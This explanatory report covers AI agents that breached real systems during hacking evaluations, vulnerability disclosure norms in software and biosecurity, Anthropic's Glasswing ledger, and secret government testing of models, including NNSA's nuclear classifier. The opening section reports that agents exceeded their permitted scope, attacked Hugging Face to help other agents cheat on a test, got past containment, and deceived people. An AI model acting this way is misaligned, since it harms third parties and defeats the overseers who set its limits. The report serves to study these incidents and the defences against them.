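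It is less clear that anyone had explained the scope to the agents. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as their developers intend) needed that instruction. Anthropic (2026) found the same gap in four incidents of its own, in which models reached real systems during tests built by an outside partner. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead significantly less often.

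A clear scope would therefore probably have prevented some of the harm, but the OpenAI case suggests that it isn't enough. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw and no other route. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face anyway. They recognised that the attack was out of scope but thought it would help other agents that were trying to cheat on the same test.

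Containment failed differently in the two cases. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI had restricted access, but its agents found a previously unknown flaw in a service inside the test environment. A conventional security reviewer would probably have objected to AISI's arrangement immediately, but might well have approved OpenAI's.

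OpenAI did have warnings, however. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same evaluation on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI paused cyber evaluations in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, fixed the problems it had found and resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. AISI ended its runs within an hour of an alert, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days.

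On 27 June, the staff on call had no limits agreed in advance, so they had to decide for themselves whether the agents' behaviour was serious enough to stop the test. Such limits might have helped, because the staff could have checked whether the agents had crossed one and, if so, ended the test.

The tests also differed from ordinary red-teaming in how they treated failure. If a human team can't break into a bank, it reports this as a good result for the bank, whereas an AI agent that can't complete a test task fails the test. OpenAI found that its evaluation of 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, which led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although it also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed. In one of Anthropic's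 incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Testers could reduce the pressure on agents by checking that tasks are solvable and by letting agents give up.

### Rules written for people

Rules of engagement assume that the tester can understand an agreement, can be held to it, and controls the tools. Conventional tools can go wrong, usually because someone has given them the wrong address, but a scanner doesn't look for another route when something blocks it.

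The closest precedent in security is the insider threat, an employee who uses legitimate access against the employer. Sinha and colleagues mention the parallel, but in September 2025 they thought that systems acting against their developers' intentions posed very little risk or were a risk only in artificial scenarios, a view that held for about ten months.

Some practitioners had noticed the gap in the rules before the incidents. *Your Autonomous Pentest Agent Might Be the Biggest Vulnerability in Your Network* (February 2026), by a red-team instructor, compares an AI testing agent to a contractor hired with no background check, confidentiality agreement or insurance. Security firms have also begun to write rules for agents. Strobes' *Best Practices for AI Penetration Testing* notes that an agreement authorising human testers doesn't automatically cover an AI agent, and that the agent's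 permitted actions need a separate list. XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* adds that technical controls must back up the contract. This is commercial guidance, not an official standard, but it allows for the possibility that a tool will exceed its instructions.

Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* draws the most useful distinction, between instructions, which an agent will probably follow, and structural controls, which it can't get around. "Can't" now looks too strong, because in July agents got through OpenAI's isolated environment, which was a structural control. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to let an agent through. AISI has concluded that testers should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a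 test. In effect, both organisations now treat the testing tool as a possible attacker, which is a considerable change for a discipline in which testers have always been able to trust their tools.

Better containment limits what a model can reach but doesn't explain why the model tried to reach it. OpenAI divided its investigation roughly along these lines. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike helped it check what the agents had done to its network and Hugging Face's, while METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' reasoning and behaviour. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but it still wants models that behave well when isolation fails.

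Such models don't seem close. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. AISI (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. For now, anyone who tests a model's hacking ability has to plan for the possibility that it will attack someone else.

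## Disclosure rules for software flaws and biological hazards

A tester who finds a dangerous flaw has to decide whom to tell, and the advice she gets depends on her field. In cybersecurity, she would normally tell the maker at once and the public a few months later. In biosecurity, many colleagues would urge her to tell as few people as possible, perhaps permanently. AI developers get advice from both kinds of specialist, and a flaw in a model can resemble either a software bug or a biological hazard.

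### How coordinated disclosure works

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a typical case goes like this:

1. The finder sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. A clock starts, traditionally set at 90 days. If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator, an outside body that puts the two in touch. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, traces much of the practice to one such body, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
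3. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a fix and releases it.
4. Users install the fix, which can take weeks.
5. The finder publishes the technical details.

Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, publishes a flaw after only seven days if attackers are already using it. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team can also delay publication to prevent very widespread harm, but it has made only five exceptions in 12 years.

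Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, explain why most security researchers support publishing flaws. Attackers can find a flaw even if nobody announces it. Customers usually can't see the risk, so a maker who expects the flaw to stay secret has little reason to pay for a repair. Secrecy also prevents other engineers from learning to avoid the same mistake. Publishing immediately would inform attackers before anyone had a fix, so the deadline is a compromise between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy.

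Hall and colleagues give an example from data privacy. Experts had long doubted that removing names from a dataset made it anonymous, but organisations kept publishing such datasets. They took the risk seriously only after researchers identified people in data from AOL, Netflix and other sources, and by then nobody could take back the data already published.

China has required software makers since 2021 to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Researchers there may not publish details before a fix is available, or share them with foreign organisations other than the maker. The state therefore learns of unfixed flaws early, and researchers cannot press a slow maker by setting a deadline for publication.

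### Why biosecurity keeps quiet

Suppose a scientist finds a gap in the world's defences against a disease. No company maintains the human immune system, so she has nobody to report it to. A vaccine or treatment might take years to develop and be expensive to distribute, and there may be no general fix. If she publishes, attackers could learn of the gap long before anyone closes it. Her discovery is an information hazard, and biosecurity specialists would probably advise her to share it with only a few people who could work on a defence.

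Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, compared the cultures of computer security and biosecurity after working in the latter for about a year. Computer security people break systems to improve them, publish tools for finding more flaws, and distrust anyone who tells them they don't need to know something. They would find it strange, and perhaps suspicious, that biosecurity people withhold information. Kaufman thinks both cultures suit their circumstances, because software has makers who can repair it and users who can protect themselves fairly cheaply. He asks readers to imagine a world that had automated everything but never developed computer security. Disclosing flaws there the way people do today could do enormous damage, because nobody would be ready to fix them.

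Ordinary biology is more open than either field. Kaufman says this is because biologists developed their customs when the main threats were natural, and a natural virus can't make use of published research. He thinks those customs are poorly suited to deliberate attacks. The 2011 dispute over whether to publish the bird flu experiments looks like a clash between the more open and more secretive cultures within biology. A developer that hires "a biologist" could therefore get someone who wants to publish nearly everything or someone who wants to publish very little.

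Kaufman regrets the drawbacks of withholding information about hazards. People who can't discuss what worries them most find it harder to decide what to work on. Outsiders have to take more on trust, and a mistaken fear can persist for years if nobody is free to check it.

### When each rule works

The choice to publish a flaw depends on whether a fix exists, how fast it reaches the people at risk, and who else could find the flaw. If a fix exists and spreads quickly, publication does little harm and pushes the maker to act. If there is no fix, publication may encourage research into one, but attackers can use the information in the meantime.

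The value of keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely attackers are to find it themselves. If that chance is 1% a month, waiting three months to disclose the flaw carries about a 3% risk that attackers will find it first. At 20% a month, the risk is about 49%, and secrecy protects people much less than it seems to.

Each field has cases that fit the other's rule. Project Zero made exceptions for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which are much harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. A biosecurity specialist might find a bug in the software that a DNA company uses to screen its orders. The software's maker can fix that bug, so coordinated disclosure would suit it well, provided the published details didn't reveal which dangerous orders had got through.

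### One flaw under both rules

Suppose a model runs on its developer's own servers and normally refuses requests for dangerous biological help. An outside researcher then finds that it gives such help in certain circumstances.

Under the software rule, she tells the developer on the first day. For the next 90 days, only she and the developer know the circumstances, while the developer reproduces the problem and tries to correct it. On day 90 she publishes her findings, and customers, safety researchers, rival developers and potential attackers all learn of them at once. This works well if the correction holds. If it covers only the exact cases she reported, readers may find close variants that still work. Rival models may also have the same weakness, and their developers will have had no time to prepare. She could tell the rivals on the first day too, but every extra recipient makes a leak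 more likely.

Under the biosecurity rule, she tells the developer and perhaps a government institute, and publishes nothing. Attackers learn nothing from her, but rival developers don't either, and they may release models with the same weakness. The developer has no deadline for fixing it. If it postpones the repair, or announces that outside testing found nothing serious, she can't correct the record without revealing what she knows. She may also be wrong about the danger. A virologist might recognise the model's answer as useless, but no virologist outside the small group sees it.

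A reasonable compromise would be to set a deadline for announcing that the flaw exists, and to withhold the circumstances for longer or permanently. She could give the details in confidence to other developers and to specialists able to judge the danger. Attackers would still learn that there is something to look for, but the announcement would put some pressure on the developer.

She could also prove later that she had known about the flaw all along. Anthropic does this for software flaws its Claude models find. It publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text itself. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

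Disclosure rules don't help if researchers are afraid to look for flaws. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the testing needed to find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to redact their findings. Developers have started to adopt cybersecurity's solution of publishing conditions for outside testers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, forbids testers to deceive the company's staff or demand payment in exchange for a report.

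### Models that cannot be recalled

A developer that hosts its own model can deploy any fix it finds to every user at once, faster than almost any software update spreads. A developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

A flaw in ordinary software usually endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the fix. If the flaw is that an AI model helps with weapons, the person running the model may want that help, and will then keep the old copy instead of installing the fix. Publishing such a flaw is like publishing a gap in the world's defences against a disease, because attackers can use it for years and the developer can't close it.

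People also adapt open-weight models and pass them on. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which others have adapted for medical use. The original developer may not know who has these versions, so even a private warning may not reach those people.

Hall and colleagues cite a warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier that openness improves security only if people really do study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. This limits one of the oldest arguments for open software, which supporters of open models can also make, that more people will study a model they can download and so find more flaws. A prompt fix does little good against misuse of an open-weight model, so developers should look for such flaws before release, while they can still decide not to publish the weights.

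The biological comparison doesn't fit every flaw in an open-weight model. If a hospital's model leaks patient records, the hospital wants the corrected version, so the software rule works reasonably well. Even when a flaw enables misuse, outsiders can sometimes protect people without changing the model. For instance, the person who finds the flaw could privately warn companies that make synthetic DNA so that they can tighten their screening.

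### Two views on borrowing the software rule

Hall and colleagues draw three main lessons for AI developers from security researchers' long experience with openness. Developers should say precisely which threats a system does and doesn't protect against. They should welcome outside scrutiny and agree on a disclosure process with researchers. And because most people can neither understand AI nor avoid it, they need institutions to check it for them.

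These lessons are persuasive for flaws that harm a model's users but weaker for misuse, which is the main concern of the biosecurity specialists whom developers consult. On misuse, Hall and colleagues rely mostly on a comparison with privacy tools such as encrypted messaging, which security researchers have defended although criminals use them too. Encryption also protects dissidents, but it is hard to think of anyone who legitimately needs a model's help to make a weapon. The paper does cite Sam Marks, who drew on Kaufman's comparison to ask whether AI is more like biosecurity, because its flaws are similarly hard to fix. That would make AI safety more of a government responsibility.

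Bieringer and colleagues go further and argue that any attempt to adapt existing reporting systems to AI security is "doomed to fail". They point out that a software flaw usually belongs to a particular program, while many known attacks on AI work against almost any model. Outsiders often can't reproduce a reported problem because the developer keeps the model and its data secret. How serious a flaw is also depends heavily on where people use the model. Confusing red with green matters more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

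Bieringer and colleagues' most important objection is that developers often can't fix the flaw. A 90-day delay makes sense if developers can use it to make a repair, but the researchers say that how disclosure should work otherwise is still an open question. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers could prepare many defences at once. They also want an independent body to oversee reporting.

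Sharing flaws in batches, with time for developers to prepare, is itself an adaptation of coordinated disclosure, so "doomed to fail" seems too strong. The proposal also needs a limit for biology. A collection of prompts that make models insult people is fairly safe to circulate, but one that reliably produces help with weapons would be an information hazard, and the independent body would have to restrict access to it.

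### More flaws than repairs

Even for ordinary software, coordinated disclosure assumed that people would find flaws slowly enough for others to fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. It records the results in a public ledger.

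The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and was unimpressed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm counted 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the maintainers of the affected software. It had not yet reported the remaining 193. On these figures, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

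That is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard, updated on 2 November, counts 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, but only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Both figures also describe a single moment, and maintainers may have had little time to deal with many of the 4,613 entries added to the ledger since early September.

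Still, human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it doesn't have enough people to validate its findings. The new service sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, which moves much of the checking to them. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that a model can write a report quickly, but a maintainer still has to recreate the conditions and work out whether an attacker could really use the flaw.

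This has been a lot of work for the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Cornelißen says that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

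VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. It takes this as evidence that the danger has been overstated. It may be right, though it sells data on software flaws and so has an interest in the subject. But the number would also be low if private reporting had worked, so the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

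### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, within a few days of each other, Project Zero and Anthropic announced that they would publish sooner:

| | Previous deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days to fix a flaw, plus up to 30 for users to install the fix | 90 days in total; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days from January 2027 |
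| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from January 2027 |

Both give the same main reason, that a flaw one person finds with AI is increasingly likely to be found by somebody else. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports an increase in these rediscoveries but gives no figure. The ledger offers some support, since VulnCheck saw the number of duplicates rise from two to more than 1,600 in two months. But some of those duplicates may come from Anthropic's own scans finding the same flaw twice.

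Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, adds a reason for Project Zero to drop the extra 30 days. Attackers can now use AI to work out almost immediately what a fix repairs. Releasing a fix therefore comes close to publishing the flaw, and keeping the details secret afterwards may give users a false sense of safety.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect when it is published. Anthropic will publish serious flaws sooner than others, while Silvanovich argues, correctly, that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. A serious flaw does more damage whether attackers find it during the wait or the finder publishes it before a fix is ready, so severity alone doesn't determine the deadline. Anthropic's distinction may still help maintainers choose what to repair first when they can't repair everything at once.

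Software makers told Project Zero that abruptly shortening its deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that engineers would fix the flaws with the nearest deadlines instead of the most dangerous ones, or would give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages partly for these reasons.

The case for prompt publication still holds for software makers with the staff to respond. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks had issued over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The case is weaker for volunteers, because a deadline that can make a careless company hire engineers can't give an unpaid maintainer more free time. If every flaw on Anthropic's dashboard reached its deadline tomorrow, up to 4,458 flaws without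 a known fix would become public, though some would turn out to be trivial or false.

It is also hard to show that publication leads to fixes. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports on dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built on a standard created by Anthropic. The five flaws that the firm had publicly identified all had fixes, while many of those it had reported privately did not. But the fixes may have led to the publicity, since researchers often wait for a fix before they publish.

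Anthropic's own record suggests that setting a deadline doesn't ensure it is enforced. In November it had still not disclosed some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The new deadlines also have exceptions. Anthropic will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, where fixes spread slowly. The deadlines also don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them.

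Faster discovery wouldn't justify the same change in biology. If AI models helped more people notice the same biological weakness, keeping it secret would protect people for less time, but publishing it would not produce a vaccine within 30 days. Biosecurity specialists would have more reason to work on defences against many threats at once, such as screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early, because these don't require anyone to disclose a particular weakness.

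## Nuclear specialists and secret testing

American law makes information about nuclear weapons design secret, so nuclear weapons scientists often have no choice about withholding a finding, while biosecurity specialists who withhold one usually do so voluntarily. The legal secrecy limits what nuclear specialists can tell AI developers and what anyone else can learn from their tests.

### Weapons scientists and deterrence scholars

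Two groups of nuclear specialists do quite different work on AI. One group is weapons scientists at government laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. These laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile. The scientists know how the weapons work, so they can judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build one.

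Arms-control and deterrence scholars study why states acquire nuclear weapons, threaten to use them or agree to limit them. Those who study AI mostly ask what happens if armed forces use it in the systems that detect attacks and carry orders. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire recalls that in 2021 an American commission on AI recommended restrictions on using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He objects when people shorten this to "no AI" in nuclear command, because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning.

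Classification separates weapons scientists from deterrence scholars. Weapons scientists with a security clearance read design information on separate computer systems. In June 2026, for instance, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon, only for such secret data. A deterrence scholar without a clearance can read a chatbot's answer about weapon design but usually can't tell whether it is right. A weapons scientist can tell, but may not be allowed to explain why. The separation isn't complete, because some people hold a clearance and also work on policy.

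Classification therefore changes the grounds on which people accept a result. In most sciences, others can inspect how the researchers got it, but with a secret test, outsiders have to rely on an authorised agency to vouch for it. The two groups could agree about the dangers of nuclear weapons and still lack the shared tests of validity that Haas requires of an epistemic community.

### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

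NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, it started with Claude 3 Sonnet, later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and planned to continue the pilot until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. In that setting, NNSA's staff could ask questions they could not have typed into an ordinary chatbot.

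After a year of this, NNSA and the company started to build a safeguard, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. They worked in stages:

1. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators. These help to distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed it to give the list to the company.
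3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, based on examples from NNSA. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

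The artificial prompts got around secrecy on both sides. NNSA could not share its classified knowledge with the company, and the company did not want to share its users' conversations with the government. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

The weapons scientists did more here than answer a developer's questions. Their list shaped a safeguard that Anthropic put into use, and Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But the public can see only part of the work:

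| Part of the work | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Secret testing | Which models NNSA tested, and roughly when | The questions, the answers and the findings |
| Risk indicators | What they are for | The list |
| Test of the classifier | Overall scores | The prompts |
| Use on real conversations | Examples of mistakes and successes | How many conversations the classifier checked and flagged |

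The partnership's present state is also unclear. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology. Claude was available across the department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to bar Anthropic from military contracts, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly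 whether the nuclear testing has continued.

According to Salem, the quarrel came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States, the kind of question deterrence scholars study. A dispute about AI in military command may therefore have ended, or at least endangered, the weapons scientists' work on what chatbots reveal.

### What the 96% means

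Anthropic reported that the classifier labelled 96.2% of the artificial prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* points out that the classifier passed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign.

All the errors were harmful prompts that it missed. They made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all the test prompts. If these figures are right, about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73), which leaves about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. Real conversations are very different from this mixture, as Anthropic says that conversations about nuclear matters are rare.

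Rarity makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would do this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 concerning conversations | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 harmless conversations | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

The filter raises about a thousand false alarms for each real case it catches, yet its accuracy is 99%, better than the figure Anthropic reported. A filter that never flagged anything would score 99.999%, so accuracy is almost useless for judging such a filter.

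The real classifier raised no false alarms in its test and may do much better than this, but 80 harmless prompts are too few to show that. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would get through 80 of them without a mistake about 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰). In the invented example, false alarms would outnumber real cases unless the filter flagged fewer than about one in 100,000 harmless conversations. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

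Anthropic has already seen some false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. If a second check like this cleared 99% of the false alarms in the invented example and kept every real case, about ten false alarms would remain for each real case, which human reviewers could probably handle.

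To judge the real filter, an outsider would need to know how many conversations it has checked, how many it flagged, and how many of those were concerning. It would also help to know how often it flags students and reactor engineers, who have good reasons to ask technical questions. Missed cases are harder to count. In the example, only five of almost ten million unflagged conversations are concerning, so even a large random sample would probably contain none. NNSA's specialists could instead write realistic, disguised test conversations, mix them into ordinary traffic and count how many the filter catches.

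Something similar happened by accident when Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts and the classifier flagged them. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic gives no numbers, and a person with something to hide would presumably be less obvious. Judging which real conversations are concerning is also hard, because Anthropic's staff can read flagged conversations but don't know the secrets. NNSA's staff do know them but did not receive users' conversations, so they may never see the borderline cases they are best able to judge.

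### Whether a chatbot adds any danger

Nuclear specialists disagree about whether even a perfect filter would prevent much harm, because the main barrier to a nuclear weapon is fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. States need expensive plants to make it, and they guard it closely. A chatbot can't supply it. Sceptics argue that a group without fissile material can't do anything with a better explanation of weapon design.

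Sceptics can also point to an experiment from the 1960s, before chatbots or the internet. The Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and in about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. If the knowledge was that easy to obtain then, an AI model has less to add now. But the physicists had doctorates and only had to produce a design on paper, so the experiment is weak evidence about people with less training or about the practical skill needed to build the device.

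Specialists who worry about chatbots can reply that the chances of overcoming each barrier multiply. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting fissile material and, if it does, a 10% chance of making a weapon that works. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model's advice raised the second figure to 20%, the overall chance would double, even though the material was just as hard to get. The risk would still be small, but even a small increase in the chance of a nuclear explosion can matter. The sceptic has to argue either that a group with the material already had a high chance of making a working weapon or that the model barely changes that chance.

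The argument is strong when the user is a lone amateur, who has almost no prospect of getting the material, but much weaker when the user is a government that already has reactors or enrichment plants and lacks experienced weapon designers. It hardly applies to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources widely. The NNSA official Wendin Smith told Axios that testing should cover "nuclear or radiological risks", so the agency's concern extended beyond nuclear weapons, though a radiological attack would normally do far less damage.

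NNSA's tests could help settle part of this dispute. If its scientists found that Claude only repeated what textbooks contain, the sceptics would have a good case, at least for the models tested. If Claude combined public facts into something the scientists would have classified, the case for a filter would be much stronger. Outsiders don't know whether the scientists found either.

### A finding that outsiders cannot check

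The classifier's existence doesn't show what the tests found. NNSA and Anthropic might have built it because Claude revealed something alarming, because the tests were inconclusive, or as a precaution after a reassuring result. Anthropic's public account would read much the same in each case.

Outsiders also can't find mistakes in the tests. Researchers from other organisations could use participants' notebooks to count the failures in the Active Site trial again, but nobody outside the secret environment can check NNSA's work this way. If a developer tells the public that government experts have tested its model, critics can't show that the testers asked poor questions or that the developer has exaggerated their findings.

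The usual argument for keeping the tests secret is that publishing them would reveal sensitive information, and this concern is valid. If a chatbot gives five different answers to a technical question about weapons, a reader with no specialist knowledge can't tell which is right, but could find out from a published score sheet. The questions alone might reveal which problems weapons scientists consider difficult. Even a warning that a certain model gives dangerous answers could lead people to use that model.

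AI developers accept this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that publications on AI and nuclear or radiological threats may create "information and attention hazards", so the Forum, an industry body, will release material only after specialists have reviewed it. A publication creates an attention hazard when it alerts people to a danger they might otherwise have overlooked.

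The reply justifies keeping the questions and answers secret. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold facts about how the testers worked, such as how many there were, how often they disagreed, and whether they compared Claude's answers with what a person could find in a library. Without the library comparison, nobody can estimate uplift. NNSA could also ask a second team with clearances, at a different laboratory, to repeat the test and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion.

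Anthropic publishes much more about biology and chemistry than about nuclear risks, although secrecy is a concern there too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports each rating that outside specialists gave the model's help, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The contents list has a long section on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear tests. Someone may still have run nuclear tests, but the card gives readers no results to assess.

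### The National Security Agency and secret hacking tests

In 2026 the US government also adopted secret testing for hacking ability, which developers and researchers had measured mostly in public. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026) cited a report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. The executive order followed on 2 June and gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks.

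The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order also sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

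Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished designing the arrangement by its August deadline. The tests cover cyberattacks, not nuclear knowledge, so they don't replace NNSA's work.

A developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't stop the NSA from classifying it as covered. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that the agency decides this with a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order lets the NSA share its assessments "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn why its model qualified.

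Keeping a benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models on its questions. But the argument for keeping nuclear tests secret is weaker for cybersecurity tests. A revealed nuclear secret stays useful to an attacker because the physics of a weapon doesn't change, while a software flaw loses much of its value once people install a fix. A computer can also often confirm, without any secret knowledge, that an attack works. The NSA could probably publish old tasks once the flaws in them are fixed.

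Openness may also be declining elsewhere in the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body under the Commerce Department, had published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. After reports that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let it keep publishing as much as possible. He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe products.

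The NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying "We want access to all the models". He didn't say which companies were taking part or whether any had provided an unreleased model. According to the article, which cites The New York Times, the agency was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that uses a model for such work will understand its abilities well, but it also has a reason to want powerful hacking models to exist, which makes a secret assessment harder for outsiders to trust.

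The White House has told developers that the arrangement won't cover open-weight models. An early warning would be most valuable for these models, because developers can't withdraw them after release.

### How arms controllers carried their ideas into policy

Earlier nuclear specialists had much more control over the questions they worked on. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes how a group of American experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control. No two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to help them predict one. Their expectations came largely from the experts' theories and abstract models of how such a war might start and how rivals might limit the danger.

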